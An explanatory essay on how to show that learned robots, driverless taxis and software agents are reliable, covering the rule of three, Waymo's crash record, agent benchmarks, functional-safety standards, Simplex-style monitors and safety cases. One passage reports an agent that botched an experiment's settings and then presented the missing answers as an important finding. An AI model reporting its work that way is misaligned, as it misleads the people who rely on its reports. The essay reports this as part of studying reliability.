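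Testing a learned policy is mostly sampling. Testers put the robot into many situations like those it will meet, count the failures, and estimate how often it will fail in situations they didn't try. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of trials and on how closely they resemble real use.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a kitchen robot carries 300 cups of coffee to the dining room without spilling one. If it normally spilled one cup in 1,000, it would have a 74% chance of doing this. If it spilled one in 100, the chance would be about 5%, and if it spilled one in 50, about 0.2%. So 300 cups without a spill are hardly any evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000, but they are strong evidence against rates much higher than one in 100.

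Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They look for the failure rate *p* at which a clean run of *n* trials would still have a 5% chance:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 cups.

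The bound means that if the robot spilled more than one cup in 100, at least 95 of every 100 such tests would include a spill. People often take it to mean that there is a 95% chance that the robot spills fewer than one cup in 100, but that chance also depends on what they knew about the robot before the test. One spill raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, two raise it to 6.3/*n* and three to 7.8/*n*, so a tester who sees one spill needs about 470 trips in total to get back to 1%.

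Testing for rare and serious failures takes far longer. To show that the robot scalds someone less than once in 100,000 cups, it has to serve 300,000 cups without a scald. One robot serving 30 cups an hour around the clock would take nearly 14 months. A hundred robots would take just over four days, but a four-day test can't show whether the robot will fail when its wires wear out or when its software reaches a certain date next spring.

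The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and typical of real use. If the robot makes all 300 trips in one kitchen with one kind of cup, the result is weak evidence of how it will do in other kitchens. Ten trips in each of 30 kitchens might be a better test. But the rule of three also applies to the number of kitchens, so even if the robot never fails in those 30, it could still fail in up to about 10% of all kitchens, possibly every day in the same homes.

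Testing many versions and shipping whichever one passes also makes a passing result less trustworthy. A robot that spills one cup in 100 has a 5% chance of passing the 300-cup test by luck. If engineers test 20 versions that are all this bad, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. A clean run is then almost no evidence of reliability, unless the engineers report the failed versions or repeat the test on the version that passed.

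When failures are very rare, as in driving, showing reliability takes a great deal of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

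Real cars do have failures, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance for more realistic aims:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one (no failures allowed) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

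The last row assumes that the testers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Smaller improvements take much longer to detect, and a 5% reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone before selling them, and would have to add simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot schemes. They assumed a fleet of about a hundred cars because Google then had 55. Ten years later, Waymo, which took over Google's project, has about 4,000.

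### The record of driverless taxis

That company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crashes, mileage and method, so outsiders can redo its calculations. Per million miles, its cars were in 0.67 crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in 3.77 on the same streets, which makes its rate 82% lower. Its cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so it estimates for human drivers.

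| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they aren't enough to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the 2013 human rate, one would expect about three deaths over that distance, and chance could easily produce one or five. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately, and counts them together with serious injuries.

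The human crash rate is harder to measure than the taxis' rate, because nobody records every human crash. Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis work. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits a stranger's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

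Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that drivers never report. American regulators require driverless-car operators to report any crash with an injury. The regulators estimate that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so every 68 reported crashes represent about 100 real ones. This is a national estimate and may be wrong for San Francisco or Phoenix, but without the correction the human benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries don't include this correction.

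Critics object that the benchmark includes every driver on the road, even drunk ones in old cars. A sober driver in a new car might be a fairer comparison. Nobody knows how many miles sober people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate, but excluding drunk drivers probably wouldn't close the gap. According to Kalra and Paddock, 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol. If the share is the same for serious-injury crashes, removing those that involve alcohol would cut the expected number from 58 to about 34, compared with Waymo's three. For newer cars, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

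A driverless taxi also has no driver to injure, and between rides it is empty. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and airbags go off whether or not the seats are occupied. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. The adjustment could help or hurt its case, depending on when its cars are busiest.

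The first large outside check came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how its researchers started from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag went off, for example, but a person complaining of pain and then leaving was not enough.

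On that basis, Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. They had 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers used judgement to sort the crashes, but a moderate error would not reverse the result. If they had wrongly left out 32 crashes, the reduction in reportable crashes would still be 52%.

The results varied by city. The rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than for people in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had started in Austin in 2024, so the sample was small. It later reported 84% fewer injury crashes there over 21 million miles, which suggests that the early result was mostly noise. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss as noise. Part of the difference from Waymo's own 90% is that IIHS counted many crashes without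 injuries, and Waymo's cars may avoid serious crashes much better than minor ones.

All of this evidence concerns Waymo, the only American operator that publishes its driverless miles. Operators in the US have to report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether those numbers are good or bad. Waymo runs fewer than half of the world's driverless taxis, and its record doesn't show how reliable the rest are.

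### Whether a better average is enough

Waymo's cars crash less often on average than human drivers, which is good evidence that fewer people get hurt when they replace human-driven miles on the streets studied. The average is weaker evidence that a pedestrian can safely step out in front of a particular car on a particular street the week after a software update.

Total harm can fall while some people face more of it. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that beating the average driver doesn't make a car acceptable if it puts more risk on vulnerable road users, or drives in ways that would count as negligent in a person. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, which partly addresses this objection. But seven pedestrian crashes are too few to show whether they mostly involve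 a particular group, such as wheelchair users.

Odd failures are another difficulty. Other road users can often recognise a drunk driver because they have seen drunk drivers before, but a machine may fail in ways that nobody expects, like the driverless taxis that stopped in large groups in Wuhan and San Francisco. Crash rates capture little of this. If a stopped taxi blocks a fire engine, the crash count doesn't change. If a driver swerves around the taxi and hits a lamp post, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison, because police records also leave out vehicles that made no contact. This makes the comparison fair, but odd failures need a separate count.

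Front-to-rear crashes were the most common kind, accounting for 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. The reduction in these crashes was only 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. A car can do little about a careless driver behind it, which probably explains much of the gap. But sudden braking for no visible reason would produce the same pattern, and the totals don't show which vehicle hit the other.

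Waymo's percentage advantage over human drivers also varies by city, mostly because the human benchmark does. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The same cars would have a much smaller advantage in a town where people already crash rarely, and perhaps none on roads unlike those where they have driven. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it.

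Software updates make the evidence go out of date. Waymo's 271.3 million miles mix every software release since it began driving without human drivers. Waymo notes that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that researchers on earlier safety technology, such as automatic braking, also pooled different versions and even different manufacturers. Pooling releases is reasonable for measuring what a technology has done so far, but less so for predicting what the next release will do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states the general principle that nobody can presume evidence from one configuration still holds after a material change.

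The driving record of a single release could be just long enough to show that it is safer than human drivers, but not that it is as safe as the release before it. Suppose a release drives 24 million miles before it is replaced and has no serious-injury crash. By the rule of three, its rate is at most 0.125 per million miles, below the human benchmark of 0.21. But at Waymo's average of about 0.01 per million miles, the expected number of such crashes over that distance is only about 0.25. A release five times more dangerous would still have about a one in four chance of having none.

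Developers therefore need tests that they can repeat on every release. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software in simulations of them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A developer who runs the old and new releases through the same situations only has to examine those where the releases behave differently, and needs far fewer cases than if they compared two separate crash records. But a library of human crashes contains only mistakes that people make, so developers also have to add each unusual failure of the software itself. Even then, the library won't include new kinds of failure that haven't occurred yet.

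Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Crash figures later serve as a check on that argument. This approach is sensible, though it leaves the public relying on a judgement made inside the company.

### Robots with general skills

A driverless taxi does one job, and its operator can count crashes per mile. A household robot may have to load a dishwasher, fold a shirt and open a jar it has never seen, and it can fail differently at each task in each home. Developers usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the task.

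In a recent comparison on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, and the previous version of Fable, 5.1, scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Its score more than doubled in one release, but it still failed about one in every three attempts. Programmers also set the physical properties of simulated objects, such as how slippery a glass is, so the results may not carry over to real robots.

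A high score under fixed conditions may also drop sharply when the conditions change slightly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested leading robot-control models on simulated tasks while varying one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the layout of objects, the camera angle or the robot's starting position. Modest changes to the camera angle or starting position cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Changing the wording of the instructions made little difference, but further tests suggested that this was because the models largely ignored the instructions and did what they had learned to do in a familiar scene. These models are now a year old and newer ones may do better, but the result shows why a success rate should be reported with the conditions it was measured under.

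Real robots are slow to test, so laboratories often make only 10 or 20 attempts per task. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20, its measured success rate is 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 68% and 99%. Another robot that succeeds in 15 of 20 may be just as good. So few attempts can show that a robot is able to do a task, but not that it is reliable enough to be left alone with a frail resident.

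A buyer can get more useful evidence than most published scores provide by running the robot in their own kitchen, on their own tasks, with staff present to step in. If the robot makes 300 supervised trips without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 1% on its failure rate per trip in that kitchen. The staff should also record near misses, because frequent near-drops will reveal a weakness sooner than a count of broken glasses. After an update, they should repeat at least part of the trial.

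### Software agents

Software agents are much cheaper to test. An operator can run a thousand copies of a booking agent overnight on copies of travel websites, and three million test bookings without a failure would bring the bound down to one failure in a million. At ten cents each, the bookings would cost 300,000 euros. Checking the results is harder. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one correct booking in 1,000, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms over three million bookings. An agent that fails once in a million bookings would produce only about three real failures, mixed in with the false alarms.

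Even carefully made tests contain errors. Researchers found mistakes such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only the other 26. Agents looked much better at judging their own work on these tasks than on the full set, where an agent that was right and confident could lose marks because the answer key was wrong.

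Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task, which an average success rate doesn't show. Of two agents that each succeed 60% of the time, one might always succeed on the same 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance on every task. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they can't rely on the second for any task. To tell such agents apart, the researchers ran each task five times and scored an agent's consistency on it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

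One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. The researchers repeated tasks, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Over that period, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA.

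Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with a broken tool, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. One would expect the reverse from a person.

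In newer models, stated confidence matches the average success rate better. But on GAIA, the newest models got no better at separating their successes from their failures, and some got worse. An operator needs that ability to send only the doubtful cases to a human. Calibration is not enough, because an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but gives the user no idea which results to check.

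The researchers kept harmful actions out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare. But an AI model judged the violations, so these findings depend on that model's reliability.

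The study used only two benchmarks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. Later figures suggest that consistency is still a problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, the model would have about a 91% chance of success on each attempt. It could also be that the model always gets 62.5% of the questions right and always fails the others. The second case would be much easier to manage, but an operator would need the results for each question to tell which applies.

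Agents look less capable on tests of real work than on most benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has human judges compare agents' work on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, with what a paid professional delivered. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. When the test first appeared, the best agent did so on 2.5%.

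The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research, and marked each result against the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper counts this as a failure, because Epoch would have sent every piece of work the two models produced back to a human author.

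In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. An employee who made this mistake would probably notice that the set-up was wrong. The agent's report was fluent and complete, so only someone who checked the settings would have known that its main result was false.

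Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its overall index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the employee standard (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). So even the highest score on the index doesn't show that a model can do this work without a person checking it. The results don't show that agents are unfit for simpler jobs, though, because a booking agent needs much less judgement than a research assistant.

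The remaining weaknesses are also becoming harder to test for. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing based on early access to Fable 5.2, describes a model that often works like an expert but still falls well short of people in places. Simple errors and invented facts no longer explain these gaps, which makes them difficult to describe, and testers need a description of a weakness before they can write a test for it.

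Evidence on one narrow task can still justify handing that task to an agent. Epoch dropped making basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A mistake there does little harm, since a person can see at a glance whether a chart is wrong. Letting an agent pay suppliers unattended requires much stronger evidence, because the money may be gone before anyone checks.

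## Which safety engineering standards carry over to robots run by learned models

By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that a robot fails dangerously less than once in a million hours would take three million hours without such a failure, or 342 years with one robot. Makers of factory machinery meet targets of this size without such a test. They rely on a few simple mechanisms to protect people and calculate how often each one can fail, so the rest of the machine can be as complicated as it needs to be. Much of this approach, called functional safety, still works when a learned model drives the robot, because the protective mechanisms can stay simple. The approach fails when every movement is harmless but the robot is doing the wrong thing, such as running a bath too hot.

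### From a hazard to a permitted failure rate

The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out the usual steps for assessing and reducing a machine's risks. The manufacturer defines the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates each risk from how bad the injury could be and how likely it is. Where the risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to design the hazard out, then add protection, and only then rely on warnings. For the drinks robot, serving coffee lukewarm in a cup with a lid removes most of the scalding risk before anyone fits a sensor.

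For the hazards that remain, engineers add safety functions, which are separate mechanisms that reduce risk whatever the main controller does. A safety function that guards against a crushed hand has to be more dependable than one that guards against a bruise. ISO 13849, the international standard for the safety parts of machine controls, assigns one of five performance levels, from *a* to *e*, based on how serious the likely injury is, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can usually get out of the way. IEC 61508, which is broader, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions in constant use, both scales limit how often dangerous failures may happen, which are failures that leave the function unable to work when needed.

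| Performance level (ISO 13849) | Integrity level (IEC 61508) | Dangerous failures per hour | On average, one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |
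| none | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

For functions needed no more than once a year, such as a valve that shuts in a fire, IEC 61508 instead limits the chance of failure each time the function is needed. The bands run from 1 in 10 at the weak end of SIL 1 to 1 in 100,000 at the strong end of SIL 4.

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes beside a worker. Its metal gripper moves at 1 metre per second and could break a wrist, so the possible injury is serious. The worker reaches in every few minutes, so exposure is frequent. An alert person can usually pull back at that speed, so avoidance is possible. Together, these answers give level d. If the arm moved too fast to dodge, the result would be level e.

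The safety function here is a stop that depends on speed and distance. A laser scanner measures how far away the nearest person is, and a small safety controller halts the arm if that person comes too close. The arm has to be at rest before the person can reach it, which gives, in simplified form:

**distance = 1.6 m/s × (reaction time + braking time) + arm speed × reaction time + braking distance + margin**

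The standards assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, the person covers 64 cm before it stops. The arm covers 10 cm before it starts to brake and 15 cm while braking. With another 20 cm for measurement errors and outstretched hands, the system has to trigger the stop when the person is 1.09 metres away. At a quarter of the arm's speed, the distance shrinks to about 51 cm, so designers usually make the arm slow down as someone approaches and stop only if they keep coming. A distance rule doesn't work for tasks that require contact, such as handing someone a glass, so those need a limit on force instead.

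The engineers then check that the stop is reliable enough. If the scanner fails dangerously 3 times in 10 million hours, the controller once and the brakes twice, the total is 6 in 10 million hours, because the stop needs all three parts to work. That rate is within level d. The sum has to include common-cause failures, and designs at this level usually have two channels so that one fault can't disable the stop.

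The permitted rate applies to one machine, so a thousand such arms each working 4,000 hours a year could have up to four dangerous failures a year in total and still meet level d. Most would hurt nobody, because a self-test would find the fault before anyone came near the arm.

### Why a learned model has no such failure rate

This arithmetic works for scanners and brakes because their parts break more or less at random, and manufacturers have counted how often thousands of identical parts break. A program with a mistake, however, fails every time it receives the input that triggers the mistake. IEC 61508 therefore has no failure rates for software. Instead, it sets rules for how engineers must specify, write, review and test software, and the rules are stricter at higher safety integrity levels.

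Those rules depend on tracing each piece of code back to a requirement, which nobody can do for a learned policy. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes: those where existing safety standards are enough, those where extra methods can fill the gaps, and those where no known methods can. A small image classifier that recognises hands near a blade might fall in the second class. A large model that turns spoken requests into movements probably falls in the third. The report is guidance, so a manufacturer can't obtain a certificate against it. The committee behind it has been working on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

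The report also ranks uses of AI by how much safety depends on them. The lowest rank covers AI that plays no part in any safety function and is separated well enough that it can't interfere with one. Robot makers mostly aim for this arrangement.

### Letting an unproven model run inside proven limits

The best-known way to pair an unproven controller with a proven one is the Simplex architecture, which the engineer Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment and updating them while the equipment was running. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine but comes with no guarantee. A safe controller does little, perhaps only braking, but engineers can prove that it works. A monitor watches the machine and switches to the safe controller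 when the situation becomes risky.

The monitor has to act before a collision, so at every step it checks whether the safe controller could still take over in time. Suppose the drinks robot rolls at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 cm to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 10 cm before the next check. The learned policy can therefore drive until something is 35 cm away. The proof depends on the brakes, the distance sensor and basic physics, not on the policy's millions of parameters.

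The robot's stopping distance also depends on the floor. On a wet floor it might brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared and need 1.1 metres to stop. A monitor set for dry floors would then let it hit someone, but one set for wet floors would stop it whenever anybody walked past. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The learned controller gets only as much freedom as the proven safe region allows, and that region is often smaller than it could be. They prepared several safe controllers and calculated the region for current conditions while the robot was moving. Their design kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults and when its main controller had learned to drive by imitation.

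A common alternative to replacing the model is a safety filter, which adjusts the model's commands. The filter interrupts the work less, but Jäger and colleagues point out that it can make the machine jitter between corrections.

The monitor adds little if it relies on the policy's own camera network, just as a second brake adds little if the same model controls both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours a backup with a different kind of algorithm or sensor. A valid proof can also fail in practice if it rests on hidden assumptions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a robot's stopping distance changes with its tools and load, so limits checked with an empty tray may be wrong when the tray holds six full cups.

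*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends monitors of this kind alongside testing, because nobody can yet fully verify a realistic learned system. Test results help engineers decide which failures to watch for and where to set the thresholds.

In February 2026 the certification company SGS certified an industrial robot arm from the American company Mantis Robotics to ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, and to ISO 13849-1, according to Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026). The arm works without a fence, using sensors to detect approaching objects and adjusting its speed in response. All 47 of its safety functions reach performance level d. Mantis calls it the first fenceless high-speed arm with such a certificate. Its top speed is 10 metres per second, fast enough to cross its 90 cm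 reach in a tenth of a second, so it presumably runs that fast only when nobody is near. The certificate covers the arm and its safety functions. The safety limits still hold if a customer connects a learned policy to choose the movements, but SGS hasn't checked whether the policy does its task correctly.

The design works in software too. A payment service that rejects any charge over 300 euros protects the traveller from a booking agent's most expensive mistakes, whatever their cause.

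### Hazards that a certified safety layer can't detect

For collisions and crushed fingers, certifying the safety layer nearly removes the need to certify the model. But a care home has other hazards, for which certifying the safety layer alone is not enough.

Rachman and colleagues open their essay with a resident asking a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath. A robot could fill the tub with scalding water without moving too fast, pressing too hard or coming too close to anyone. The safety layer can be extended to cover this hazard. British safety guidance says that bath water for vulnerable people should not exceed 44°C, and a valve that enforces this limit is simple enough to certify.

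Giving out medicine is harder to make safe, because a robot that hands a resident the wrong pills may still grip perfectly and stop gently. A barcode reader could check the box against the resident's prescription, as hospitals already do, but it wouldn't detect that a visiting daughter gave the same pills an hour ago, or that the resident is too drowsy to swallow.

In the third case, the safety layer can cause the hazard. Suppose a laundry robot is passing a fire door when a resident steps in front of it. The protective stop works as designed, and the robot blocks the exit for as long as the resident stands there. A designer could mark fire doors on the robot's map as places where it may not stop, but the robot would then need another safe response when a person gets in its way.

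Engineers can move a hazard into the safety layer if they thought of it beforehand, a sensor can measure it, and a fixed limit separates safe from unsafe. Bath temperature meets all three conditions. Giving a resident a pill does not, because no fixed limit determines whether this resident should have this pill now. Even the drinks robot fails the second condition, because none of its sensors can tell that a resident needs thickened water. The care home could let only the kitchen prepare drinks and put each resident's name on the cup, which works but takes the decision away from the robot. For every hazard that fails one of the conditions, the home has to narrow the robot's job, add a human check or rely on the model's judgement.

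### How well robot models judge hazards

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement with pairs of tasks that need the same movements. In one pair, the robot hands a baby either a toy or a knife. In another, it plugs something into either a harmless slot or a live socket. A robot that can do the safe task but refuses the dangerous one has shown some judgement, while a robot that fails at both may just lack the skill.

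Researchers trained robot models only on safe demonstrations, then asked them to perform both safe and dangerous versions of the tasks. As the models got better at the safe tasks in simulation, they also got better at the dangerous ones. On a real arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby, a model called π₀ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. It handed over the safe object 89% of the time and the dangerous one 82% of the time.

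Completion rates understate the problem. In simulation, π₀ finished 33% of the dangerous tasks but came close to causing harm in 61%. Most of the difference came from dropped objects and missed targets, mistakes a better robot would not make. An ordinary success rate would also count handing over the knife as a success, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends counting four outcomes: safe success, safe failure, unsafe success and unsafe failure.

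Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, they added an equal number of examples in which the robot starts on a dangerous request and then backs away. The share of dangerous tasks that the real arm completed fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and it did safe tasks as well as before. The 0.4% represents two completions in 500 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. Even at 0.4%, a robot that received one dangerous request a day would carry one out about every 250 days, or 6,000 hours, whereas a level d safety function may fail at most once in a million hours. The refusal examples also came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs of scenarios that look almost alike, such as those that differ in what the robot hands the baby.

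The other remedy put an AI judge between the model and the arm. The best version caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test, but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. It also raised false alarms on a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. The judge has the same position as a Simplex monitor, but nobody can certify it in the same way because it is also a learned model.

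Larger tests gave similar results. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 500,000 situations, partly from hospital injury reports. They tested models with and without a "constitution", a written list of rules for the model. The best result, 84.3% agreement with the desired answers, came from rules that AI had drawn from the data, which beat rules written by people. Newer models have probably overtaken those used in both benchmarks, but an error rate of about one in six would have to be far lower before the model's judgement could count as a safety function in a home.

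### Hazards without a fault, and safety cases

Nothing breaks in any of these examples. Carmakers faced the same problem earlier. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white lorry trailer in Florida because the system didn't distinguish it from the bright sky. Every part worked, so a standard about broken parts was of little help.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality in road vehicles, which concerns hazards that arise when a working system does something dangerous. Engineers search for conditions that cause this, such as glare, unusual objects or a driver who trusts the system too much. They fix the ones they find, and test widely to make it unlikely that many more remain. The method suits the care robot well, since a scalding bath is a hazard of this kind. But a car does one job on roads that have rules, while a general robot may receive any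 request that a resident can think of, so its engineers can't say how much of the range of possible situations they have searched.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, requires the maker of an autonomous product to argue in a safety case that the product is safe, as Waymo does for its releases. An independent assessor checks the case, but the standard doesn't prescribe tests or set a pass mark. Philip Koopman, who has criticised comparisons with the average driver, led the drafting. The standard concentrates on driverless vehicles, though its method isn't specific to them.

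A safety case for the drinks robot could start with the claim that software version 7 may carry covered drinks below 50°C along the ground-floor corridors of one home, between breakfast and supper. Smaller claims support this one. The robot won't knock anyone over, because a level d stop limits its speed near people. It won't scald anyone, because the dispenser can't heat drinks further. It won't choke anyone, because the kitchen labels thickened drinks and a nurse checks the labels. Each claim has its own evidence, such as a certificate, a test record or a rota. The case also lists its assumptions, such as dry floors, so that staff know when it stops applying. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that the case should name the changes that require new evidence, and a new model version would be one of them.

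The safety case is probably the most useful of these practices for learned robots, because it can combine a calculated failure rate, a test result and a nurse's routine in one argument that the robot is safe. Its weakness is that the people who write it usually want the product approved. Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage their writers to look for evidence of safety when they should be looking for ways the system could fail. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

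### Which robots the standards cover

If the care home wanted to buy a walking humanoid, the most developed product standard, ISO 10218, would not cover it. ISO revised the standard in February 2025. According to ISO (2025), Part 1 covers robots for industrial settings and treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so whoever installs it still has to assess the finished application with its tools and surroundings. Part 1 excludes medical and healthcare robots, robots that move around, robots that lift people, and any place open to the public or to adults who don't work there. Several of these exclusions would apply to the care home.

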